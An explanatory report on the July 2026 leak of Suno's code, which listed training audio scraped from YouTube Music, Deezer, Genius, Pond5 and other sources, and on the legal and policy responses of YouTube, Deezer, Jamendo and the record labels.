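# Reactions of YouTube, Deezer, record labels and artists to the July 2026 Suno leak

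## What did the July 2026 leak show, and how did Suno answer?

On 15 July 2026, the news site 404 Media was the first to publish details from source code that a hacker had taken from Suno, an American company whose AI system generates songs. The code included instructions for collecting audio from YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer, the lyrics site Genius and several music libraries, along with counts of the hours Suno had gathered. Record labels had been suing Suno since June 2024 for copying their recordings to build its system.

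### Suno and its product

Suno released a beta version of its song generator in July 2023, first through a channel on the chat platform Discord and later on its own website. A user types a description of a song, with lyrics if they like, and gets two audio files within seconds. Ten songs a day are free. In a court filing of 1 September, Suno (2026) said that 500 songs a month cost $8 and 2,000 cost $24.

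By the summer of 2026, Suno was a large business. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, reported that more than 100 million people had used it, 2 million paid for it, and users made 7 million new tracks a day. As of February, subscription revenue was running at more than $300 million a year, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Six weeks before the leak, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), announced in *The Next Chapter for Suno* that investors led by Bond Capital had put in over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, more than double the company's valuation seven months earlier.

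### How a model learns from recordings

Suno's system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno’s Mikey Shulman*, the chief executive explained that the company models raw sound waves instead of encoding music theory. It also chose autoregression, a method in which the program builds a song piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it.

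To train such a program, developers give it part of a real recording, have it predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the actual sound, and adjust the program's numbers to reduce the error. Over tens of millions of recordings, the program learns general patterns in music. Suno (2024), in its first answer to the labels' lawsuit, gave as examples how the drum beat varies from country to hip-hop and the usual structure of a pop song. Text attached to the recordings, known as metadata, lets the program connect sounds with words such as "synth-pop". Suno says the finished model contains no library of songs and does not paste samples together.

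Before any of this can begin, the developer needs copies of the recordings. Suno made its copies by scraping, which means collecting material from websites automatically and in bulk. The lawsuits are about those copies, and the leaked code is part of the system that made them.

### The breach and the report

The hacker, who goes by ellie.191, told 404 Media that they got in by infecting a Suno employee with Shai-Hulud. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* describes Shai-Hulud as a supply-chain worm, a malicious program that spreads through the shared software components developers install and steals their logins for cloud services and for GitHub, where companies store code. The hacker claimed no particular motive beyond liking to hack things.

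Have I Been Pwned, a public register of stolen data, dates the breach to 25 November 2025 in its entry *Suno* (2026). Suno says it found the intrusion that month. The public learned of it from a journalist almost eight months later. By then, Suno had closed its funding round and decided not to notify the customers whose records the hacker had also taken.

The leaked material came from an anonymous thief, whose word alone is weak evidence, but other evidence supports it. Suno did not call the code a forgery, though its spokesperson called it outdated. Have I Been Pwned lists the breach as verified. One of the logged figures also agrees with a number from an unrelated source. Jamendo, a Luxembourg music-licensing platform, had sued Suno on 29 June, two weeks before the leak, alleging that Suno trained on a dataset of roughly 55,600 Jamendo tracks. The leaked code records 3,726 hours under Jamendo's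 name. That averages four minutes a track, about what one would expect if the two figures describe the same collection.

### What the files contained

The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, a comment in one file listed the sources the system would use and noted that it would filter out anything that was not music. A file called "youtube_music" recorded 2,013,545 music clips at its last update. Another file gave the hours of audio in nine datasets. The table shows the hours 404 Media reported and each dataset's share of the total, calculated from those hours.

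| Label in the code | Apparent source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 29.8% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock-music library | 62,117 | 16.3% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | Genius | 17,615 | 4.6% |
| deezer | Deezer | 12,287 | 3.2% |
| jamendo | Jamendo | 3,726 | 1.0% |
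| free sound | Freesound, a library of sound clips | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music site | 103 | under 0.1% |
| Total | | 381,813 | 100% |

It would take about 44 years to play all 381,813 hours. If "ytm" stands for YouTube Music, as it almost certainly does, the two YouTube sets make up about 70 percent of the audio. Deezer, which also appeared in the headlines, accounts for about 3 percent. Pond5 got much less attention, although the code logs five times as much audio from it as from Deezer. Pond5 says it has 2.5 million tracks. If they average three minutes each, the logged hours would equal about half of its catalog.

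The 113,879 hours and 2,013,545 clips in the "youtube_music" set work out to an average of 3.4 minutes a clip. That is a typical song length, which suggests that Suno was saving whole tracks rather than short excerpts. The clip count and the hours come from separate files, possibly updated at different times, so the average is reliable only if both files describe the same set, though the plausible result makes that easier to accept.

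The nine datasets hold at most 44 years of distinct audio, because the same song could appear in both YouTube sets and the Deezer set, and the published figures give no way to remove duplicates. Suno probably collected much more. At 3.4 minutes per track, 381,813 hours is fewer than 7 million tracks, but Suno has told the court that it used tens of millions of recordings. Either the datasets grew after someone wrote the comments, or the comments left out other datasets. 404 Media presented the figures as covering at least some of the scraping.

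A dataset's name also doesn't show how Suno filled it. The clearest example is Genius, which hosts no songs but publishes lyrics and lets Apple Music subscribers play tracks through its pages. The code logs 17,615 hours of audio under its name. Suno may have taken lyrics from Genius and matched them to recordings found elsewhere, but that is a guess. 404 Media said it could not tell from the files exactly how Suno had scraped the platforms other than YouTube. The code gave more detail about YouTube, including the use of an outside proxy service, which relays requests through other computers.

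The code also showed that Suno had searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get singing without the instruments. Suno had also used the PodcastIndex directory to list some 420,000 podcasts, each with at least five half-hour episodes, and had tried to download about a million hours of them. Five half-hour episodes from each podcast would total 1.05 million hours, more than two and a half times the nine datasets combined. It is unclear how much of that audio Suno obtained. Suno also builds text-to-speech models, for which recorded speech would be useful training data.

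### What Suno had already conceded

It was already known before July 2026 that Suno had trained on a vast amount of copyrighted music. In its August 2024 answer to the labels, Suno wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". It added that the data probably included many recordings owned by Universal, the largest of the labels. On the same day, Suno's chief executive publicly defended the practice in *The Future of Music* (Shulman, 2024), comparing the model to a child who learns to write rock songs by listening to rock.

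The 2024 filing left out where the music came from. 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on ‘Essentially All Music’* noted at the time that Suno had not explained exactly how it scraped the songs. The AI Musicpreneur's *AI Music News* (2026) reported that on 29 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the leak, Suno asked the court to seal the total number of audio files it had trained on. Its chief technology officer, Georg Kucsko, argued that rivals could use the figure to measure their own systems against Suno's.

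So the leak added names and volumes, as well as the a cappella searches and the podcast plan. YouTube was the least surprising name. The labels had accused Suno in September 2025 of taking their recordings from YouTube, and they had good grounds. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* cites a judge's order, which records that Suno acknowledged to the labels in May 2025 that it had used open-source tools to download YouTube audio. The labels therefore knew about YouTube fourteen months before 404 Media's readers did. Suno formally admitted this on 1 September 2026, seven weeks after the leak, in reply to a new version of the labels' complaint. Nothing shows that the leak prompted the admission, but it confirms that the leaked code was right about YouTube, while the Deezer and Genius entries remain unconfirmed.

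Why the source of a file should matter, when Suno had already conceded the copying, comes down to two pieces of American law.

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Courts weigh four factors, which UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. Suno argues that its training files are intermediate copies, which nobody hears and which serve only to produce new, non-infringing songs. It cites rulings that let Google copy whole university libraries to build a searchable index of books, and that let a games company copy Sega's software to make competing games. It also relies on the law on sound recordings, which lets anyone imitate the sound of a record as long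 as they do not reuse the recorded sounds themselves. If that makes the output lawful, only the training copies remain in dispute.

The labels reply that the use is plainly commercial and that machine-made songs compete with the recordings they were built from. The two sides disagree most about this competition, which falls under the fourth factor. Suno's best precedent on that point is the Sega case, because the copying there also led to a rival product. The labels respond that a service that generates so much music so fast could flood the market and drive down the value of human recordings. Going by the leaked figures, the 7 million tracks that users make each day would total nearly 400,000 hours if they averaged 3.4 minutes, slightly more than all nine datasets contain.

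Stream ripping means turning audio or video meant only for streaming into a file that can be kept. YouTube sends a song to the listener's device for playing, and a program such as yt-dlp, the free tool that Suno admits using, saves it as a file. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the practice as including the bypassing of the streaming service's security measures. Suno admits the downloading but denies the labels' remaining allegations, so whether it bypassed any such measure is in dispute. The labels' claim over the bypassing is separate from their claim over the copying, and Suno's fair use defence is aimed at the copying. A "youtube_music" entry in the code can therefore hurt Suno in a way that its general admission about the open internet could not.

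### Suno's reply

A Suno spokesperson told 404 Media in a statement that the company's models had learned from "publicly available music files and related metadata" on third-party websites, as Suno had already stated in public filings. That sentence did not name the websites or repeat the assurance about paywalls and passwords that Suno had given the court in 2024. Music Business Worldwide compared that assurance with the leaked list and noted that Deezer and Pond5 both require payment for access. This is awkward for Suno but does not prove that it got past a paywall, because how it obtained the Deezer and Pond5 audio is unknown.

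The phrase "publicly available" in that reply blurs the difference between access and permission. Anyone can play a song on YouTube for free, but that is different from having permission to keep a copy or build a product from it.

The spokesperson then said the breach was a limited incident that was quickly contained and primarily involved old source code Suno no longer used. The company also said no sensitive personal information was compromised. Five days after the leak, Have I Been Pwned added the breach to its register with 55,282,226 email addresses, which makes "limited" hard to defend as a description of the customer data.

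The code's age matters less than Suno's reply implies, because a company can stop using a scraper and still sell a model trained on what it collected. Suno released three versions of its model during 2024, within the period the code appears to cover. When it settled with Warner Music Group, one of the labels that had sued it, in November 2025, Suno promised to withdraw its older models during 2026, Music Business Worldwide reported. Those models were still running when the leak appeared. On 10 August, Suno repeated that it would withdraw them all once its new models, developed with the music industry, were ready. Axios reported the launch of those models on 9 September. It is not publicly known which of the older models were trained on the nine datasets.

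The rest of the statement dealt with imitation. Suno said that it keeps artist names out of its training metadata because it wants people to make new songs rather than copies of existing ones. The spokesperson also described filters that stop users from naming an artist, song or album in a prompt, and from uploading lyrics or recordings that match existing works. The blog post *Suno Hack and Audio Scraping* quotes this passage at length. Suno had made similar points before the leak. It described its block on artist names to the court in 2024, and The AI Musicpreneur found much the same argument in a LinkedIn post that Suno's Jack Brody published on 11 June 2026.

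Suno's answer also addresses a question the code did not raise. The leak concerned what went into the model, and leaving a singer's name off a recording does not take the recording out of the training data. A model can also learn the sound of a voice with no name attached. In a dispute over the model's output, UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment say that they got close matches to particular recordings with prompts describing details such as subject, genre and vocal style, and that even looser prompts could produce songs resembling specific artists. Suno had dismissed the labels' earlier tests of this kind as a misuse of the tool that gave the court little evidence of how real customers behave.

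Finally, the spokesperson pointed to a disclosure that Suno had filed under a California law on AI training data. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, as posted on the company's help pages in December 2026, reports more than 100 million music audio files and says that collection began in 2023. The sources it lists for the music models are mainly material from Suno's users and licensed content from partners. It names no websites, so readers cannot use it to check any row of the leaked table. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, which covers the speech models, is much closer to the July statement and uses nearly the same wording about public files on third-party websites. Unlike the music disclosure, it also says that Suno abides by all paywalls and does not create logins to collect training data from sites that require them.

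## How did YouTube respond?

Searches turned up no public statement about the leak from YouTube or its owner, Google. YouTube may have written to Suno privately, or answered a reporter whose story did not appear in the searches. In December 2026 YouTube changed how it pays for AI songs, but the reasons it gave were unrelated to scraping.

Most of the audio listed in the leaked Suno code appears to come from YouTube Music. Google had usually commented when reporters caught other AI companies taking YouTube videos.

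### What YouTube said about earlier scraping

YouTube's best-known statement about AI companies training on its videos dates from April 2024. OpenAI had recently shown Sora, a video-generating model, without saying clearly what it had trained the model on. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that he had no first-hand knowledge of whether OpenAI had used YouTube's videos, but that downloading them or their transcripts would be a "clear violation" of the terms of service. Days later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train its language model GPT-4. Google replied that it knew nothing of OpenAI's practices and that it acted against scraping when it had a clear legal or technical basis.

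In July 2024 Proof News found that Apple, Nvidia and others had trained models on a dataset of subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos. A Google spokesperson said the company had taken action over the years against unauthorised scraping, but did not answer questions about particular companies. 404 Media then reported that Nvidia and Runway, which makes video generators, had downloaded YouTube videos in bulk. Google referred to Mohan's earlier remarks in response.

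These statements are more than two years old, and none of them concerns Suno. YouTube's view of Suno is still easy to guess from them, because Suno admits to the kind of downloading that Mohan described. In the earlier cases, Google restated its rules without accusing anyone by name, and YouTube is not publicly known to have sued OpenAI, Nvidia, Apple or Runway. Google does not seem to have restated its rules in July 2026.

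### YouTube's interests in the dispute

Music is a large business for YouTube, and it depends on licences from the companies now suing Suno. YouTube (2025) reported paying the music industry more than $8 billion in the twelve months to June 2025. It had over 125 million Music and Premium subscribers, counting free trials, and more than 2 billion logged-in viewers watched music videos each month. The money comes from advertising and subscriptions, which depend on people listening through YouTube, and someone who has ripped a song no longer needs to return to YouTube to hear it.

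YouTube also runs the protection at the centre of the labels' circumvention claim. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) describes the labels' accusation that Suno got around the measures YouTube uses to block unauthorised downloads. The main measure is the rolling cipher, a changing code that hides the addresses of YouTube's media files. Suno objected that the labels were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them. YouTube is not a party to the case, but a ruling on whether the law protects the cipher would affect later attempts to stop rippers.

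Both of these interests put YouTube on the labels' side, but its parent company's AI business complicates matters. Google released a music generator called Lyria 3 inside Gemini, its AI assistant, on 18 February 2026, so it competes with Suno for the same users. A defeat would hurt Suno, but a broad ruling against training on unlicensed recordings could also threaten Google, unless it can show that it had permission.

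### The Lyria lawsuit

On 6 March 2026, independent musicians led by David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, filed a proposed class action against Google in federal court in Illinois, seeking to represent everyone in the same position. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026), they allege that Google built Lyria 3 with 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music, without permission. If that is right, Google used slightly more audio than the roughly 266,000 hours listed under the two YouTube labels in Suno's leaked code.

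Google asked the court in June to dismiss the case. Such a motion argues that a complaint fails even if its factual claims are true, so a defendant can argue that the alleged conduct was lawful without admitting to it. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru, in *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026), summarises Google's argument that the musicians cannot show it trained on their songs, and that if it did, YouTube's terms gave it the right. Under those terms, anyone who uploads a video lets the company reproduce it, distribute it and make derivative works from it. Wieduwilt, in *Google says YouTube uploaders licensed their music for AI training*, quotes the motion as describing "a broad licence" that "authorised the conduct alleged in the complaint", and points out that this argument does not rely on fair use.

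Google says it had permission, which is a very different defence from Suno's claim that it needed none. It remains unclear whether Google trained Lyria on uploaded songs, because the company declined to comment when The Verge asked. O'Brien (2026), in *Google won’t just admit it’s feeding YouTube creators to its music AI*, concludes that Google almost certainly considers itself free to train on uploads. That is a reasonable reading of the motion, though Google could claim this right without having used it.

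In their answer, which MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026) reported on 29 June, the musicians challenge the licence in two ways. They first argue that it is too narrow, because it permits use of uploads "in connection with the service", which they say does not include feeding whole catalogues into a competing music generator. Their argument is helped by the fact that Lyria 3 sits in Gemini, a separate product from YouTube. But the licence in YouTube's American terms also mentions the business of YouTube and its affiliates, and Google can say that Gemini is part of that.

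They also argue that Google has not shown who agreed to what. They deny that they personally uploaded any work, accepted the version of the terms Google relies on, had authority to bind every owner of rights in the songs, or granted AI-training rights work by work. They say a declaration from Google's lawyer cannot settle those points before any evidence has been heard. This objection is stronger than it may sound, because independent musicians often reach YouTube through a distributor, a company that delivers songs to many services at once, and a song can have several owners. In those cases, Google would need to trace its licence through contracts that are not between the musicians and YouTube.

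Even a complete victory for Google would not help Suno, because uploaders grant their licence to YouTube, and Suno has never claimed to hold one. Google can therefore argue without contradiction that its own use of the songs is lawful and Suno's is not. Musicians may not find this distinction very comforting, since they say both companies built a song generator from their recordings without asking or paying them.

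### The December change to payouts

On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that it was removing fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts. Waleed Diab, who heads YouTube's business dealings over recorded music, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that subscription money "should benefit the people who make the music". The post also introduced a tool that scans YouTube for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice, so that the artist can ask YouTube to remove them or let them stay.

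Services pool subscription money and divide it by share of plays, so the payout change shifts money from fully AI tracks to all other tracks. Suppose the pool holds $100 and fully AI tracks get 2 percent of plays. Under the old rule, those tracks earn $2. Under the new one, the other 98 percent of plays share the whole $100, so each play is worth about 2 percent more.

AI songs can stay on YouTube and still earn advertising money. Diab told Flynn (2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*) that YouTube prefers guardrails to removing whole categories of content, and that musicians who use Lyria or another AI product to assist their work can still earn revenue and appear in recommendations. YouTube has not published a test for when a track counts as fully AI. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that YouTube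 will rely on its own detection technology, disclosures and digital watermarks. These methods can identify AI in a track, but they don't settle how much human work keeps it from counting as fully AI.

No known source links this policy to the leak. YouTube's stated reason was a flood of cheap songs, which Diab told the Financial Times was "pulling market share and money away from human artists", though he said the effect on artists' income had not been significant so far. The newspaper also reported that music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change and had pressed Spotify to do the same. In YouTube's announcement, Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, called the policy "a very meaningful step". If the effect on income was still small, YouTube probably made the change in large part to satisfy the labels.

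The timing also suggests that YouTube would have acted without the leak. According to Diab, Mohan had made dealing with low-quality AI content a priority at the start of 2026. The streaming service Tidal had stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music in June, as 404 Media reported in *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI Generated Music*. Another YouTube rule, which restricts earnings from repetitive AI videos, took effect on 16 July, one day after the leak, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). That date looks like a coincidence, because YouTube presented the rule as a clarification of existing policy and a day is too short to write and introduce it.

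The policy also covers only the songs that AI systems produce, not the scraping. YouTube could decide whether to pay for Suno's songs separately from whether to sue over the scraping.

### Suno's reply

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, endorsed the payout change in a blog post on 7 December, but reports differ on how fully. Faisal (2026), in *Suno Backs YouTube's AI-Music Crackdown With 'Human-Authored' Badges and Liner Notes*, quotes him as writing "We agree with YouTube's decision". Schwarzkopp (2026), in the German trade magazine's report *Suno-CEO pflichtet YouTube bei und setzt voll auf Selbstauskunft*, writes that he agreed with the spirit of the decision. The wording may differ because Suno edited the post after publishing it, though that is a guess. The difference matters because a company can agree with the spirit of a rule but oppose applying it to its own customers. Schwarzkopp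 notes that Shulman does not say in the post whether Suno would support excluding purely AI-generated tracks.

Shulman wanted payment to depend on human effort and intent, not just on the tools a musician used. He gave the example of an artist who writes, arranges and records a song in ordinary music software and then remasters it in Suno. He said a simple disclosure should be required for a song made from a single low-effort prompt. He also promised two features within weeks. The first, Liner Notes, will let creators share private links with a platform or distributor to show how much human work went into a song. The second is an optional "human-authored" badge for songs with a minimum verifiable amount of human creativity.

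Suno has not published that minimum. Faisal reports that in practice it means using more than one prompt, which would be a lenient requirement if it stays. Boles (2026), in *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge*, objects that Suno would be awarding the badge to music made with its own product, and to users who profit from having it. No streaming service has to accept the badge. Still, Suno's records would be useful evidence if platforms could check them, because Suno can see how a user built a song, while YouTube receives only the finished audio.

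Suno also said that users make more than 80 percent of its songs in Custom Mode, where they can shape the lyrics, style and structure, and the rest in Simple Mode. That figure shows which mode people chose but gives little indication of how much they wrote. Suno's users were making 7 million tracks a day in the summer, so if the same split applied, up to 1.4 million a day would have come from Simple Mode.

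Wilson (2026), in *Suno users slam the music app's 'audacity' after it supports YouTube's ban*, reports that some customers threatened to leave over the endorsement. Boles finds Suno's support for a YouTube rule awkward because Suno has admitted training on YouTube audio, but he does not suggest that the admission or the leak led to the rule.

### Why has YouTube not sued Suno?

No YouTube lawsuit against Suno has been reported, and no explanation from YouTube has surfaced. Any account of its motives is therefore a guess, though some guesses fit the facts better than others.

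Lack of proof is a poor explanation for YouTube's response, at least since the autumn, because YouTube would not have to rely on a hacker's files. Suno formally admitted the downloading in September and, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), did so again in court on 20 October.

Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that YouTube has been slow to act against AI music because it earns its money mainly from advertising, so AI songs do not take money from a shared subscription pool as they do elsewhere. The December policy partly supports this, since YouTube excluded AI songs from the subscription pool but let them keep their advertising income. However, the argument applies to hosting AI songs and not to scraping, because YouTube earns no advertising income from a program that saves audio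 to Suno's computers.

A more plausible motive is that, in a lawsuit, Suno's lawyers could demand documents about how Google trained its own music model, Lyria, which Google has declined to explain in public. In a roughly similar case, the 2024 New York Times report said that some Google employees knew OpenAI was harvesting YouTube videos and did not intervene because Google was using YouTube transcripts for its own models. Google denied knowing what OpenAI was doing and said that its agreements with creators allowed its own use. Those agreements would give Google an answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but they would not keep embarrassing documents out of the case.

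The simplest explanation is that the labels are already suing. They own the recordings, which YouTube does not, so they hold the copyright claims and could win the largest damages. YouTube could sue over its terms of service, which forbid such downloading, but it would be paying for a second case while the labels' case tests whether the law protects its cipher. YouTube loses little by waiting, and doing so is consistent with its conduct in 2024. Google has been willing to bring such a case itself. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, for bypassing the protection on Google's search pages, under the same section of copyright law that the labels are using against Suno.

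## How did Deezer and the other named sources respond?

On 21 July 2026, six days after the leak, Deezer issued a statement about AI songs that people upload to its service, but it did not mention Suno's scraping. Searches in English and French found no comment on the leak from the company or its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Un hacker pirate Suno et dévoile comment l'IA musicale a pillé YouTube*, covered the story for the French technology site Numerama the day after it broke, with Deezer in the headline. Jamendo, one of the smaller sources in the code, was already suing Suno when the leak appeared.

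### Deezer's position on AI training

Deezer is not known to have addressed whether Suno took audio from its service, a question the leak raised. Before the leak, it had taken a clearer public position on AI training than YouTube. In September 2025, Deezer (2025) described itself as the only streaming platform to have signed the global statement on AI training, a 2024 petition against using creative works to train AI without a licence, and Deezer (2026) repeated this in January. By that standard, Suno was wrong to train on recordings without licences, wherever it got them.

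The July statement, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), reuses much of the background material from January almost word for word but omits the paragraph about training and the petition. On that subject, it keeps only a survey finding that people want musicians paid when AI companies train on their work. The timing is weak evidence that Deezer chose to avoid the subject of Suno, because the company revises this material from one release to the next and may have dropped the paragraph before the leak.

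### Deezer's rules for AI songs

Since January 2025, Deezer has used software that detects songs made entirely by AI. Song generators leave small traces in the sound, usually inaudible to people. Each generator's traces are different, so the software can also tell which one made a song. According to Deezer, it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At June 2026 upload rates, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than ten human ones.

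Since June 2025, Deezer has labeled tracks that its software flags as AI-generated and kept them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Its main stated concern is fraud, in which someone uploads AI songs in bulk, has bots play them and collects a share of the royalties. Deezer pays nothing for the fraudulent plays it catches. When it introduced the labels, Deezer (2025) put AI tracks at about 0.5 percent of all streams and said that up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent. By January 2026, it put AI tracks at up to 3 percent of streams, with up to 85 percent of those fraudulent. At the 85 percent rate, genuine listening to AI songs would be less than half a percent of all streams.

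AI's share of uploads is far larger. In January, Deezer was receiving about 60,000 AI tracks a day, or 39 percent of new music. The share then rose to 44 percent, Deezer announced in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*. In June, Deezer received an average of 90,000 AI tracks a day, and their share passed half, although a note in the July release limits the claim about the share to peak days. The January figures imply about 94,000 other tracks a day. If AI tracks were about half of uploads in June, the number of other tracks had hardly changed, so nearly all the growth came from AI.

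In July, Deezer said it would start deleting AI tracks that people use for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. Lanternier described this as a step "to safeguard the rights of artists and songwriters". Neither reason for deletion depends on how the generator's maker got its training data. Deezer says it can tell which generator made a track, so it could single out Suno's songs to punish the company for scraping, but it announced no such plan. Its July payment policy was milder than the one YouTube adopted in December, because Deezer withheld money only for fraudulent plays.

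Deezer has also offered licences for its detection software since January 2026. Billboard uses the software to check its charts, and Sacem, the French body that licenses music for songwriters and publishers and pays them royalties, has tested it. Deezer therefore has a commercial reason to publicise the large number of AI songs. Its numbers may still be right, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

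Deezer's latest statement on the subject, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, by its press contact Wendel (2026), came out on 17 November. Polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and 80 percent wanted labels on all AI music, including songs made only partly with AI. Sixty percent of streaming users wanted fully AI songs kept out of the main charts, as did 52 percent of respondents in the previous year's survey. Wendel also reports that 74 percent of streaming users believe their playlists contain no fully AI music, while Deezer's data show such tracks in 57 percent of people's playlists. The comparison is rough because it sets survey answers against Deezer's records.

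### Did Suno get past a paywall?

Deezer and Pond5, which both charge for access, appear in the code. This seems to contradict Suno's assurance to the court about paywalls and passwords, but the contradiction isn't clear because people can hear some audio on those sites without paying.

There were other ways to get audio from Deezer. In 2023 and 2024, when the code appears to date from, Deezer had a free tier supported by advertising. It also let software developers fetch 30-second previews of songs through a public interface, without a subscription. The 12,287 hours logged under Deezer's name would equal about 1.47 million previews, or about 211,000 whole songs of three and a half minutes. 404 Media reported a clip count for YouTube Music but none for Deezer, so the hours could be either previews or whole songs.

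If Suno collected previews, it did not go through a paywall or need a password, and its assurance to the court was accurate. It would still have copied parts of a very large number of recordings.

Copying full songs would be harder for Suno to explain, because listeners need an account to play them on Deezer's free tier. A program that saved songs from that tier would have avoided the paywall but gone behind a password. If Suno used a paid subscription, it could say it had respected the paywall by paying, but a subscriber buys only the right to listen, which doesn't cover building a training set. Suno may also have got the audio from someone else who had copied it from Deezer, or taken only song information from Deezer and found the recordings elsewhere.

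Previews would have been the easiest to collect in bulk, but whole songs are more useful for training because a half-minute preview cannot teach a model how a song develops from beginning to end. The clips from YouTube Music seem to have been whole songs. Suno's promise not to create logins covers only its speech models, which is a reason to ask whether it used logins for music but does not show that it did.

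Stock libraries such as Pond5 let customers preview tracks before buying them, usually with an audible watermark over the music. Suno could have collected these previews without paying, but the watermarks would have made them poor training material unless Suno found a way to remove them.

Deezer may be able to find out what happened on its own service, because a program that fetched hundreds of thousands of songs, or more than a million previews, would appear in its server records. But Deezer may not have kept its records from 2023, and if it has looked, it has not published the result.

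### Genius, Pond5, Freesound and the score library

Music Business Worldwide's report on the leak contains no comment from Genius, Freesound, the International Music Score Library Project, Pond5 or its owner, Shutterstock. They may have commented elsewhere.

Shutterstock has the most obvious financial complaint, because it sells training data. In July 2023, it agreed to let OpenAI train on its images, videos and music. If the 62,117 hours under Pond5's name came from Pond5, which Shutterstock owns, Suno took without payment what Shutterstock was offering to AI companies for a fee. Genius is in a weaker position because it does not own the recordings, and songwriters and publishers own the copyright in most lyrics.

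Freesound and the score library give material away, but some of it has restrictions on how it can be used. The Music Technology Group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona runs Freesound. Uploaders choose among Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on set conditions, and some of which forbid commercial use. The score library mainly offers sheet music whose copyright has expired, along with recordings. Anyone may copy a Beethoven score, but the orchestra or its label may still own the rights to a modern recording of it. The 19,514 hours logged for the library could therefore be a mixture of free and protected material.

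Suno's use of two of these sources, Jamendo and Freesound, had been public for years. According to Jamendo's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), a table of training data for Bark, an audio model that Suno released in spring 2023, listed Jamendo and FSD50K, a collection of Freesound clips. The leak gave much larger amounts for both sources than most people would have known about.

### Jamendo's lawsuit

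Jamendo belongs to Winamp Group, a Belgian company. More than 40,000 independent musicians have put over 500,000 tracks on the platform, where people can listen free for personal use. Businesses buy a licence to use a track in a film or advertisement, and the musician gets up to 60 percent of the price.

Around 2019, Jamendo and the Music Technology Group (MTG) built the MTG-Jamendo dataset to help researchers develop software that labels music automatically. MTG describes it as containing more than 55,000 full tracks, with 195 different tags for genre, instrument and mood. Anyone could download it, but a notice on the download page limited it to non-commercial research and academic use. Other uses required written permission from Jamendo.

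Jamendo accuses Suno of using this dataset to build a commercial product. Its main evidence was the table published with Bark, which attributed about 919 hours of audio to Jamendo. Although Suno released Bark free of charge, Jamendo argues that training it was a commercial use because Bark became the basis of the song generator that Suno now sells.

Jamendo's dispute with Suno was more than a year old when the leak appeared. Jamendo says it discovered the use of its music in early 2025 and proposed a licence, but Suno did not respond. In July 2025, Llama Group, now called Winamp Group, threatened to sue both Suno and the chipmaker Nvidia (*Jamendo Reaffirms Commitment to Legal Action Over Unauthorized Use of Its Music*, 2025). Jamendo sent Suno an invoice that September and says Suno confirmed receiving it within days but never paid. Jamendo sued Nvidia on 22 June 2026 and Suno a week later.

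The complaint against Suno had six counts:

- copyright infringement of the dataset as a compilation
- copyright infringement of individual tracks for which Jamendo holds exclusive commercial rights
- breach of the dataset's Creative Commons licence
- breach of the terms of use on Jamendo's website
- unjust enrichment, meaning that Suno unfairly kept a benefit at Jamendo's expense
- unfair and deceptive business practices under Massachusetts law

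The first count relies on a narrow kind of copyright. Music Business Worldwide's *Nvidia hit with US copyright suit claiming it trained AI models* explains that US law does not protect facts, but does protect an original selection and arrangement of them. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that the arrangement needs some creativity, not just effort. Jamendo says its staff chose the tracks and reviewed the tags by hand. Suno could point out that the musicians originally supplied the tags, as MTG acknowledges. It could also argue that it wanted the sound of the songs and had little use for Jamendo's arrangement. The second count avoids both problems because it concerns the music itself, but it covers only the tracks to which Jamendo has exclusive rights.

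Jamendo asked for at least €17.8 million, which seems to be based on a price it had already tried to charge Nvidia. IT之家's *英伟达被诉未经授权用数万首音乐训练AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the Nvidia suit, gives that price as €289 for each of 55,600 tracks, or about €16.1 million, plus interest. The complaint against Suno gives only a range for the size of the dataset, 55,000 to 56,000 tracks.

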